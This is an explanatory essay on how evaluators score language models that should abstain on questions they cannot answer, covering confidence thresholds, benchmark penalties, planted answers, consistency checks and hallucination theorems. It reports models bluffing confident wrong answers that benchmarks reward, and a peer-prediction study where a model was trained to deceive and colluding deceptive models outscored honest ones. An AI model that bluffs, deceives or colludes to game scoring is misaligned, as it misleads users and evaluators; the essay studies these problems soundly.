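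Small changes in format mattered much more than the threshold. On 500 of the questions, the models abstained 20% of the time at the 75% threshold. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", the rate rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. On an average of 13.5% of the questions (40% for one version), a model abstained at one threshold but answered at a stricter one, which is inconsistent unless the threshold itself changed the model's confidence in its answer.

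A model might abstain at every threshold because it thinks it has less than an even chance of being right on almost every question. Moon therefore ran a further test that supplied the probability. The model saw its own answer, the stated probability that it was correct (say, 70%), and the threshold, then chose whether to answer or abstain. On a measure where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Some of them gave their own opinion of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, so the test doesn't isolate one cause of the low score. The versions did better, at 0.18, when the prompt described the choice without including a question.

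Larger models seem to respond more to the threshold, though not enough. According to Moon's summary of the *Nature* paper's case study, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they all scored below a model that always abstains. Moon also cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models in the prompt that they would score 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile above 70% confidence. They also asked the models to state their confidence and listed five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstained, they made it give its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

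Without special instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered 97% of a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of its answers were wrong. It withheld 64% of its errors and gave 81% of its right answers. Simply telling it to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut errors to 22% of its answers, but it answered only 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

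Zong and colleagues report that their prompt targets abstentions 28.7% better, on average, than ranking answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number. Results for the three models vary widely and work out at about 8% worse for GPT-5 mini, 16% better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 78% better for Llama 3 8B. So the prompt may mostly help models whose stated confidence is a poor guide to whether their answers are correct.

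Here too, the size of the stakes did not affect answers as it should have. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 to 100, so that GPT-5 mini should have answered only when more than 99.4% sure. The share of its answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When they raised the reward for abstaining to 40 points, the model should never have answered, since a right answer earned only 1. It became more cautious but still gave about two-thirds of the answers it had right. Moon interprets this as models responding more to whether abstaining earns something than to how much it earns.

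An evaluator can avoid relying on the model's arithmetic by asking for its confidence and applying the threshold afterwards. Moon tried this with the probability each model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct, after correcting those probabilities on questions with known answers. At a threshold of 50%, the models answered 46% of the questions and earned about 0.18 points per question, compared with 0.05 for the prompt that offered "I abstain". At 75%, there was no clear difference. At the 75% threshold, the method did worse than always abstaining when the correction came from an easier set of trivia questions. All these experiments use factual recall, so we don't know whether models apply thresholds any better to questions they could answer by calculation.

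### What leading benchmarks now reward

At least one prominent leaderboard penalises wrong answers. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that rewards right answers, deducts points for wrong ones and doesn't penalise declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores 0, so the test in effect sets a confidence target of 50%. At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

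Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is a model's wrong answers as a share of all the questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined. By late 2026 the company listed Gemini 4 Argon lowest at 4%, followed by another Gemini 4 model at 11%. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, reports that version 5.0 of the company's overall index gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate 5%. These weights set an unstated confidence threshold for answering, which depends on the model's results. An extra guess raises the index if its chance of being right is above about 56% for a model that is right on half the questions and wrong on a tenth, or about 43% for a model that is right on a fifth and wrong on a fifth. Kalai and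 colleagues wanted explicit thresholds partly so that developers would not have to work them out.

Artificial Analysis defends a penalty for wrong answers to factual questions, but says that attempts which may fail are useful in other work, such as writing new software features. This seems right when the user can easily check the result. A program that fails its tests wastes some time but misleads no one. A model that offers two factors of a product also does little harm, because anyone can multiply them. But a user who gets only the last digit of a factor cannot check it, so a wrong digit deserves a heavier penalty than a wrong pair of factors, even though the problem is the same.

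### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Marking also goes wrong when a test has no place for a correct refusal. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made steadily larger:

- Tower of Hanoi, moving a stack of disks between pegs one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one;
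- Checker Jumping, swapping two colours of checkers along a line with one empty space;
- River Crossing, ferrying pairs of people in a small boat under rules about who may be together;
- Blocks World, rearranging stacks of blocks into a target order.

A program checked every move, and a solution counted only if it was complete and correct. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they had tokens left. Giving them the procedure for Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. The researchers took these results as evidence of a basic limit on how these models reason.

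Within days Alex Lawsen posted a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus credited as co-author. The reply pointed out that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs cannot be solved with the three-person boat they specified. A computer can confirm this for six pairs by searching every way to place twelve people and a boat on two banks, of which there are at most 8,192. A model that correctly replied "This is impossible" would have scored zero, the same as one that invented an illegal crossing.

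The reply also argued that some answers were too long to write. Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. At about ten tokens per move, that is over 300,000 tokens, while the limit for two of the main models was 64,000. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they solved the 15-disk puzzle in under 5,000 tokens. But this is a slightly different test, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model might recall without being able to carry out the steps.

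The output limit cannot explain the whole collapse. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens, and models were already failing at around that size. Lawsen's reply calculated that models would run out of tokens at fewer disks, because it assumed that the tokens needed grow with the square of the number of moves. They actually grow in proportion to the number of moves. Lawsen later wrote that he had meant the paper as a joke and that it contained errors. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a follow-up by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, supports the reply on River Crossing and the original paper on Tower of Hanoi. When they used only River Crossing puzzles that have solutions, models solved some with over 100 pairs. On Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could give the solution in stages.

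The River Crossing failures at six pairs and above were scoring errors. The Tower of Hanoi failures at eight to ten disks look real, but we can learn almost nothing from those at 15 disks, because a perfect solver would also have failed.

### Marking the two kinds of question separately

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model solves the problems it can and admits when it can't should score the two separately. The evaluator's products suit this well because their difficulty depends mainly on their length.

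1. Fix the budget, and check that each question has an answer and that a full reply fits within the output limit, with room for the working.
2. Find the model's limits on a separate set of products. For each length, require an answer and count how many are right. Lengths where the model is nearly always right are in reach, and lengths where it does no better than 25% are out of reach. Those in between form a third group.
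3. In the real test, state the confidence target and the penalty, offer "I don't know" as a reply, and ask for a probability for each digit. After an abstention, ask for a best guess, as Zong and colleagues did.
4. On questions in reach, mark answers against the confidence target. Count abstentions, wrong answers and replies that ran out of tokens separately.
5. On questions out of reach, give no credit for luck. A model that asserts a digit gets the average value of a guess, which is −0.5 at a target of 50%, whether or not the digit is right. Compare its probabilities with the best available forecast, which has a Brier score of 0.75.

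The second step uses separate products because a lucky guess would otherwise make a hard question look easy. The number of products also matters. On 100 products that a model can't factor, guessing will usually get between about 17 and 33 right, so 30 right answers are no sign of ability.

The evaluator should also decide in advance what counts as abstaining. In Moon's main test, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence, but a language model grader counted another 7.7% as abstentions based on what followed. A reply such as "It ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9" would also be hard to classify. It is best treated as an abstention under the confidence target, and its extra information can be credited under the Brier score.

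The last table shows why a combined score isn't enough. Three hypothetical models each receive 100 short products that they can factor and 100 long ones that they can't, with a confidence target of 50%.

| Model | Accuracy | Points on short products | Points on long products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 62.5% | 100 | −50 | 50 |
| Abstains on half the short products and all the long ones | 25% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
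| Answers the short products and abstains on the long ones | 50% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Accuracy ranks the bluffing model first. The total correctly ranks the third model first, but it ties the bluffing model with the one that gives up too early, even though their developers need to fix opposite faults. Since each model has its own limits, an evaluator comparing models should also publish results by the length of the product, so that a weak model can't look good just because fewer questions count as within its reach.

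## How can evaluators check answers too hard to work out?

Evaluators can't compute a Brier score or apply a confidence target without an answer key. They have one for the 2,048-bit products only because they chose the primes first. For most hard questions, such as whether an unproved conjecture is true, nobody has an answer key. Evaluators can still check an answer after the model gives it, wait for someone to settle the question, look for contradictions between answers, or design rewards so that honest reports score highest. The evidence gets weaker roughly in that order.

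### Planted answers

An evaluator can plant an answer by choosing it first, then building a question from it that nobody else can feasibly solve. Both multiplication and encryption work for this. With encryption, the evaluator picks one of four equally long words at random, encrypts it with a secret random key, and asks which of the four it was. A model that can't break the encryption should assign each word a probability of 25%.

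A small test could use 300 products of random 1,024-bit primes, chosen so that exactly 75 of the smaller primes end in each of 1, 3, 7 and 9. The model gives a probability for each digit and then its best guess. If it can't factor the products, it should get about 75 right. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 300) = 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. About 19 times in 20, a model that guesses at random among the four digits will get between 60 and 90 right.

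That is enough to expose serious overconfidence. A model that states 40% on average and gets 75 right is off by 15 points, or six standard errors. The test can't distinguish a model that states 28% from one that states 25%. Measuring the success rate to within one point would take about 7,200 products, which a laptop can generate in under an hour, though the model's replies would cost more. The evaluator should also mix in some short products, to see whether the model states 25% only for numbers it can't factor or for every number.

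If a model got 120 of the 300 right, a leak would be a more likely explanation than a breakthrough in factoring. For example, the program that chose the primes may have started from a guessable number, such as the date, and a model that can run code could then generate the same primes.

Models can guess the planted answers to some puzzles better than chance without solving them. Suppose the evaluator secretly decides which of 1,000 statements are true and writes random clues such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", discarding any clue whose three parts are all wrong. Each part can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations, and discarding one leaves seven. Each part is right in four of those seven. A model could therefore guess whether a statement is true by counting how often the clues list it as true and how often as false.

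Planting gives the strongest evidence of all these methods, but it only works for questions that evaluators can build from a known answer, so it can't test a model on whether an open conjecture is true. A model's training data may also contain many statements that factoring large numbers is infeasible, so its low confidence about the prime factors may not carry over to a hard question that it doesn't identify as hard.

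### Answers that are easy to check

If a model gives both prime factors of a number, the evaluator can check them by multiplying, without an answer key. This works even on numbers that nobody has factored before. But it can't score a bare "7" or a credence of 25%, and it can't show whether a model that abstained gave up too early. This kind of check may also confirm only one of the two answers to a yes-or-no question. An assignment of true and false that fits every clue proves that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows a short way to prove, for puzzles in general, that no assignment fits.

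For mathematical claims, the model can write a proof in a formal language, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step. This removes nearly all doubt about the reasoning, but the formal statement may still differ from the question. For example, someone might translate "the smaller prime factor of *N* ends in 1" as "some divisor of *N* ends in 1". The proof takes one line, because 1 divides every number. Lean would accept it, but the evaluator would learn nothing about the prime factors. Evaluators can guard against such errors by testing the translation on an easy case. The smaller prime factor of 3233 is 53, which ends in 3, so the original claim is false for 3233, but the faulty translation is true.

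Many arguments have no formal version, so people have to check them by reading. That may get harder as models improve. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), researchers trained a model on grade-school maths problems with a reward only for correct answers. It became good at the problems, but human checkers judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately than those it wrote before training.

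### Waiting for the answer

In 1977, the inventors of the RSA encryption system challenged readers of *Scientific American* to factor a 129-digit number. One of them, Ron Rivest, estimated that it would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored it in 1994 with better methods and about 1,600 computers. The smaller prime factor ends in 7, so anyone who had written down a credence for that digit in 1977 could then have scored it.

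Delayed resolution needs a dated record that nobody can change and a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as settling the question. This method can score credences as well as answers, but the developer may have retired the model by the time the results arrive.

Another problem is that the questions people settle aren't a random sample. Suppose a model gives 80% to each of 1,000 conjectures, and 800 of them are true, so it is perfectly calibrated. Over the next ten years, mathematicians prove 50 of the true ones and find counterexamples to 50 of the false ones. Only half of the settled conjectures are true, so the model looks overconfident by 30 percentage points.

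In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from open questions. They began with about 3 million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept those that were at least two years old and had many views and votes. Language models and then human reviewers cut the list to 500. Most are scientific or mathematical, but some can't be settled by computation, such as requests for the title of a half-remembered novel.

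Nie and colleagues had no answer key, so they used language models to screen the replies before people read them. In the standard procedure, a model checks whether each reply addresses the original question, whether it is free of factual and logical errors, and whether it is correct. The model runs each check three times and rejects the reply if the reply fails any of them. The researchers tested several such procedures on 500 answers to Humanity's Last Exam, which does have a key. About 65 of the answers were right. The most precise procedure approved 40 answers, of which 16 were right, so it rejected about three-quarters of the right ones. Its verdicts were correct 85.4% of the time, slightly less than the 87% it would have scored by rejecting everything. It was still useful, because it raised the share of right answers among the answers people had to read from 13% to 40%.

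Making the screening stricter didn't reliably help. When Nie and colleagues increased the rounds of questions from three to five, with OpenAI's o3 as the screener, the share of approved answers that were right fell from 31% to 26%. Different screeners also ranked the answering models in different orders, so a leaderboard based on screening alone would be unreliable. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that a proof assistant would be a stronger check on some of the mathematical questions, but they wanted a method that would work across all subjects.

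On the open questions, the best model of mid-2025 produced an answer that passed the screening 15% of the time. Across all models, 144 questions had an answer that passed. People had checked 91 of these when the paper appeared and judged only 10 correct. A common fault the screening missed was citing references that don't exist. Newer models would presumably do better, but the gap between 91 and 10 is a good reason not to assume an answer is correct because another model approved it.

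UQ collects answers but not credences, so it can't measure calibration. Evaluators could easily collect a credence with each answer and score it once someone settles the question.

### Looking for contradictions

An evaluator who can't judge any single answer can ask several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) made this a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The evaluator finds questions whose true answers must satisfy some relation, then looks for answers that violate it.

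One of their tests used chess, where nobody can work out the result of perfect play from most positions. If a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting it can't change who should win. They took 200,000 random positions of this kind and compared the ratings that Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, gave to equivalent boards. Its ratings run from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). They differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In each of those 180 or so cases at least one rating was badly wrong, but the test doesn't show which. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling, so a low failure rate on random questions is only weak evidence that a system is reliable.

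The same approach works for credences. Suppose a model gives 60% to "the smaller prime ends in 1 or 3" and 60% to "it ends in 7 or 9". Exactly one of these statements is true, so the model is open to a Dutch book. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure such violations by the profit that a trader could guarantee in a market where trading moves the price. A trader who moves a price from *a* to *b* gets ln(*b*/*a*) dollars if the statement is true and ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)) if it is false. Here the best plan is to move both prices from 60 to 50 cents. The trader then gets

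ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041,

or about 4 cents, whichever statement is true. In general, for credences *a* in a statement and *b* in its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)),

which is zero when *a* + *b* = 1. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 1 cent or more as a violation, which is roughly what credences of 50% and 60% would allow. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check on 58% of the pairs they made from prediction-market questions and 52% of those from news stories.

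A model can pass this check without being accurate, because the formula compares its credences only with each other. Credences of 90% and 10% pass, and so do 50% and 50%. A model that is certain of 7 for every product, and rules out the other digits, never contradicts itself but is wrong three times in four. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question also passes several of their ten checks.

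Consistency might still be a useful sign of accuracy, since good forecasters may tend to have both, but the evidence is mixed. Among the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, those that broke a rule about conditional probabilities more tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that broke it more tended to forecast slightly better. Paleka and colleagues also built a program that adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules it enforced, but not reliably more accurate. Training a model to pass consistency checks could therefore make the checks a worse measure of accuracy without improving the model's answers.

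These were forecasts of events. For questions about mathematics, an evaluator also has to choose relations that the model could feasibly detect, such as the link between the last digits of the two primes. Enforcing every logical relation would require the model to be logically omniscient.

Evaluators can also use consistency checks before the answer to a question is known. Paleka and colleagues wrote 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so an evaluator can test a model's answers for contradictions now and measure their accuracy once the questions resolve.

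### Paying for the true result

Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, considered a buyer with little computing power who wants an answer from a solver with a lot. The buyer can't check the answer, but can choose a payment that is highest on average when the answer is true.

Their main example is counting. Take the clue "A is true or B is true". There are four ways to make A and B true or false, and three of them fit the clue. The buyer asks the solver how many fit, and the solver reports *y*. The buyer then picks one of the four ways at random and checks it, which is easy. Let *b* be 1 if it fits and 0 if it doesn't. The buyer pays, in dollars,

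2 − 2(*b* − *y*/4)<sup>2</sup>.

This is the Brier score turned into a payment, with the solver's count treated as a forecast of whether a random case will fit.

| Reported count | Payment if the case fits | Payment if it doesn't | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.00 | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| 1 | $0.875 | $1.875 | $1.125 |
| 2 | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| 3 | $1.875 | $0.875 | $1.625 |
| 4 | $2.00 | $0.00 | $1.50 |

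The true count pays best, and this also holds for a long list of clues about 50 statements, where the buyer still checks only one of the 2<sup>50</sup> cases. For the evaluator's primes, it would be simpler to pay for the two factors and check them by multiplying. The scheme is more useful for counts, because nobody knows a short way to prove that a count is right.

However, the extra payment for being exactly right can be tiny. With 50 statements, a count that is off by one costs the solver about 10<sup>−30</sup> dollars. A solver who checked 10,000 random cases and reported the share that fit would lose at most 0.005 cents on average. In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015) study the "utility gap", the amount a solver loses by misreporting. If the gap is too small, a solver may return a default answer instead of computing one. They let the buyer question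 several solvers separately and compare their answers. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) develops protocols in which a wrong result costs the solvers a substantial part of their payment.

A model that can't do the count maximises its expected payment by reporting its honest estimate. This helps calibration, but it means the buyer can't tell an estimate from a computed result. Azar and Micali assume that the solver can always compute the answer and leave open whether a buyer could tell such a solver from a limited one.

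These theorems are about solvers who maximise their payment, which language models may not do. In the experiments by Moon and by Zong and colleagues, models responded poorly to rewards and penalties described in a prompt. A developer using such a scheme would probably have to make the payment part of the model's training.

### Scoring models against one another

In peer prediction, nobody checks even a sample. An evaluator scores each model by how well its answer helps to predict what other models say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a third model, which they call the expert, to make the predictions. If *A<sub>s</sub>* is the answer they are scoring and *A<sub>t</sub>* is another model's answer, the score is

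log Pr(*A<sub>t</sub>* | *A<sub>s</sub>*) − log Pr(*A<sub>t</sub>*).

Suppose the expert gives *A<sub>t</sub>* a probability of 25% at first and 50% after reading *A<sub>s</sub>*. Using base-2 logarithms, *A<sub>s</sub>* scores 1. If the probability falls to 12.5% instead, it scores −1. The idea is that a model that understands a problem can help the expert predict both the right answer and others' mistakes. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs about how their answers are related, none can raise its score by lying while the others are honest, and no other stable arrangement gives any of them a higher score.

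Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions from standard benchmarks, using the answer keys only to measure the results. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert about a sixtieth of its size. The retrained model recovered most of its lost accuracy. It recovered less when a 7-billion-parameter model chose the better answers by judging them directly. They suggest that a weak expert works well because it can't solve the problems itself and relies more on what it reads, so misleading answers hurt its predictions more.

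The method is vulnerable when many models deceive together. In one experiment with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models outscored honest ones when they made up at least half the group. The method resisted deception better with a much smaller expert. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge.

More importantly, the honest models in these experiments could answer many of the questions, but they would be unable to work out the answers for the evaluator's 2,048-bit products. If every model replied "1, 3, 7 or 9, about 25% each", the expert would soon learn to predict that reply, and reading one reply would hardly improve its prediction of the next. The best available answer would therefore score about zero. A group of models that all copied the last digit of the product would score higher until the expert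 learned to predict that too, although none of them had factored anything.

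## Why do models answer confidently when they cannot compute?

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text from a very large collection and produces a base model. Later training turns the base model into an assistant, often by rewarding good replies. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads a base model to produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, even if its training text contains no errors. They attribute the hallucinations that remain after later training to tests that reward guessing.

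Suppose the training text contains many exchanges in which someone asks for the smaller prime factor of a 617-digit number, and the person who chose the primes replies correctly. A model that learns to imitate these replies will give a number of the right length in the same assured tone, even though it has no feasible way to find the primes that the writers already knew.

### Generating text and judging it

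Kalai and colleagues compare producing a valid reply with judging whether a given reply is valid. A language model can do both, because it assigns a probability to every possible reply. We can use it as a judge by accepting the replies to which it gives a high enough probability and rejecting the rest. A model that rarely produced errors would make a fairly good judge. So if no good judge is possible, the model must often produce errors.

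Their Theorem 1 uses these quantities:

- *c* is a prompt, drawn at random from some collection.
- *V<sub>c</sub>* is the set of valid replies to *c*, which can include "I don't know", and *E<sub>c</sub>* is the set of plausible but wrong replies.
- *k* is the largest number of valid replies to any prompt, and *K* is the smallest number of wrong ones.
- *p* is the distribution from which the training text comes, which contains only valid replies, and *q* is the distribution of the base model's own replies to the same prompts.
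- err is the probability that the model's reply to a random prompt is wrong.
- *A* is the set of replies that the judge accepts, meaning those to which the model gives a probability above 1/*K*.
- err<sub>IIV</sub> is the judge's error rate on a test in which half the replies come from *p* and half are wrong replies picked at random. IIV stands for "Is it valid?"
- δ = |*q*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)| is the difference between how often the model's replies and the training replies fall in *A*.

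The theorem states that

err ≥ 2 · err<sub>IIV</sub> − *k*/*K* − δ.

A question about the birthday of someone the training text never mentions has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so *k*/*K* is about 0.5%. If the judge cannot do better than chance, err<sub>IIV</sub> is 50%. With δ = 0, the model must then be wrong at least about 99.5% of the time on these questions.

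The proof treats accepted and rejected replies separately. Among accepted replies, the judge is mistaken only about the wrong ones. Half of the judge's test is spread evenly over at least *K* wrong replies to each prompt, so each wrong reply makes up at most 1/(2*K*) of the test for that prompt. The model produces each accepted reply with a probability above 1/*K*, so its error rate on these replies is at least twice the judge's.

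When the judge rejects a reply, it is mistaken only if the reply is valid, and these mistakes add up to half the share of training replies that it rejects. The share of the model's own replies that it rejects is within δ of that share for training replies. At most *k* of the rejected replies to any prompt are valid, and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/*K*, so it produces a valid rejected reply with probability at most *k*/*K*. The other rejected replies it produces must be wrong. Adding the results for accepted and rejected replies gives the theorem.

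### A narrow sense of "calibrated"

Kalai and colleagues call a model calibrated, in a weak sense, if δ is small. This measure compares the probabilities of pieces of text at a single threshold and does not measure the confidence a model states. A base model that picks last digits at random and adds "I'm certain" can have a δ of zero if the people in its training text also said they were certain.

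Pretraining tends to make δ small because it minimises the average of −log *q* over the training replies. Suppose 70% of training replies fall in *A* but only 60% of the model's own replies do. Raising the probability of every reply in *A* by a small common factor, and lowering the rest to compensate, would reduce this average. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of this improvement is exactly δ, here 0.10. If the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, training will keep making it until δ is close to zero.

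### Decrypting a secure message

Observation 2 applies the theorem to a computation that is out of reach. The prompt asks for the decryption of an encrypted message, and the training text always gives the right one. If there are *M* possible messages, each prompt has *M* − 1 wrong replies and two valid ones. Let β measure how far the judge beats chance, so that a judge with an error rate of (1 − β)/2 has an advantage of β. If the encryption holds the judge's advantage below β, then

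err ≥ 1 − β − 2/(*M* − 1) − δ.

With a million possible messages, β = 1% and δ = 0, the model gives a wrong decryption about 99% of the time.

More training text doesn't help a model answer questions it cannot compute, though it does help with facts such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show that, for arbitrary facts, a calibrated base model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, and repeating those facts in the training text would lower that minimum. With secure encryption, even a million solved examples would not help the model decrypt the next message.

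A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. The judge built from this model accepts only "I don't know". All the model's replies fall in *A* but none of the training replies do, so δ = 1 and the bound is negative. A model that replies "I don't know" half the time and otherwise guesses has δ = 0.5 and errs about half the time. In the later *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues conclude that models trained not to hallucinate "should be poorly calibrated". They mean that such models should depart from the statistics of their training text, though the models can still state their confidence accurately.

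Adding "I don't know" replies to the training text would reduce errors only in proportion to their share of the replies. Suppose 60% of the training replies to these prompts are "I don't know" and 40% are correct decryptions. The judge can learn to accept "I don't know", but it cannot recognise the correct decryptions, which make up 20% of its test. The theorem gives an error rate of about 40%. The model has learned how often people decline to answer, but it cannot tell which messages it should decline to decrypt.

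### Few choices and weak models

Theorem 1 says little about the evaluator's question, because there are only three plausible wrong digits. The term *k*/*K* is 2/3, so the bound can never exceed one third. For multiple-choice questions where "I don't know" is not allowed, Kalai and colleagues prove a stronger result:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/*C*) · opt.

Here *C* is the number of choices, and opt is the lowest error rate of any judge built from this type of model, whatever its settings and threshold. The formula has no δ. With four possible digits and no judge that beats chance, opt is 1/2 and the formula gives 2 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 75%, the error rate of guessing.

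The same formula gives a lower bound on the trigram model's error rate. Any classifier built from that model must label "her mind" the same way whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so it is right in one case and wrong in the other. That makes opt 1/2. Since *C* is 2, the error rate is at least 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.

A better model can remove errors of this sort. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. Models receive words as tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which hides the individual letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A better model would not help in the same way with the 2,048-bit product unless someone finds a fast way to factor.

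### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the stronger claim that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design or training. They represent the truth as a computable function *f* that assigns one correct output to each question. A model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from *f*'s on at least one question.

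Their proof is a diagonal argument, like the one Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in some family, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and list all possible questions. They then define *f* so that its output differs from the first model's answer on the first question, from the second model's answer on the second question, and so on. Every model in the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. Xu and colleagues extend this to infinitely many wrong answers per model by making *f* differ, on the *n*th question, from the answers of all the first *n* models.

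The family can include every model that runs in polynomial time, which covers all current ones. In that case *f* cannot be computable in polynomial time, or some model in the family would match it. Any of its values can still be found by running the listed models and choosing a different output. For a single model, *f* can be easy to compute, because it takes little more than running the model and changing its answer. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on the questions being hard in the way that factoring is.

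In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, since one could easily build a system that never hallucinates. It would look up a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for well-formed sums, and say "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI makes the same argument in its summary of the paper, on the grounds that models can abstain.

The two results are compatible because they count abstentions differently. Xu and colleagues allow only one correct output per question, so "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever *f* gives a different answer. They prove that no computable model can answer every computable question correctly. If abstaining were always acceptable, a model that always abstained would satisfy every *f*, and the theorem would fail. The database system shows that a model can avoid false answers, but only by leaving most questions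 unanswered. The second result matters more for the model that replies "7" to the evaluator, since nobody expected it to factor the number.

The diagonal argument also doesn't show how often people would ask the questions a model must get wrong. These questions could be infinite in number but still rare, just as there are infinitely many powers of 2 but a random large number is almost never one of them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this case. It also describes a related proof that uses the halting problem and depends on essentially the same diagonal argument.

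*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) infers from the theorem that models cannot fully correct themselves and so need outside help, such as document search or human review. Such help is useful, but the theorem is a poor argument for search, because a model combined with a search program is still a computable system and the same diagonal construction applies to it.

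### What later training does to confidence

The best-known evidence that later training changes calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Two plots in the report, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, compare the probabilities the model assigned to the options A, B, C and D with how often each was right. The base model was well calibrated, but calibration was worse after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase the reward it receives. The plots cover one old model on multiple-choice questions, and they show the probabilities of answer letters, not confidence expressed in words.

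One likely cause is that reinforcement learning rewards good answers instead of faithful imitation. Suppose a base model accurately assigns a 40% chance of being correct to one option and 20% to each of the other three. If it picks options at those rates, it will be right 28% of the time (0.4<sup>2</sup> + 3 × 0.2<sup>2</sup>). If it always picks the first, it will be right 40% of the time. Rewarding right answers therefore pushes the model towards picking the first option 100% of the time, even though that option still has only a 40% chance of being correct. The model may still have the information needed to say "40%", but the probabilities of its answers no longer show it.

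The more recent evidence concerns decisions to abstain. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the four frontier models that answered too readily in the *Nature* paper's case study. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on the same 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and right answers when the question didn't state the scoring rule. When it did, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty for errors.

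The remedy would help little with the 2,048-bit products. Two random guesses among four digits match a quarter of the time, and three-quarters of the matching answers are still wrong. If a model always guessed 7, its answers would match every time.

### Inside the decision to answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, using 1,000 questions from each of three sets. One set includes questions with no definitive answer, another questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and the third multi-step questions with a supporting document removed.

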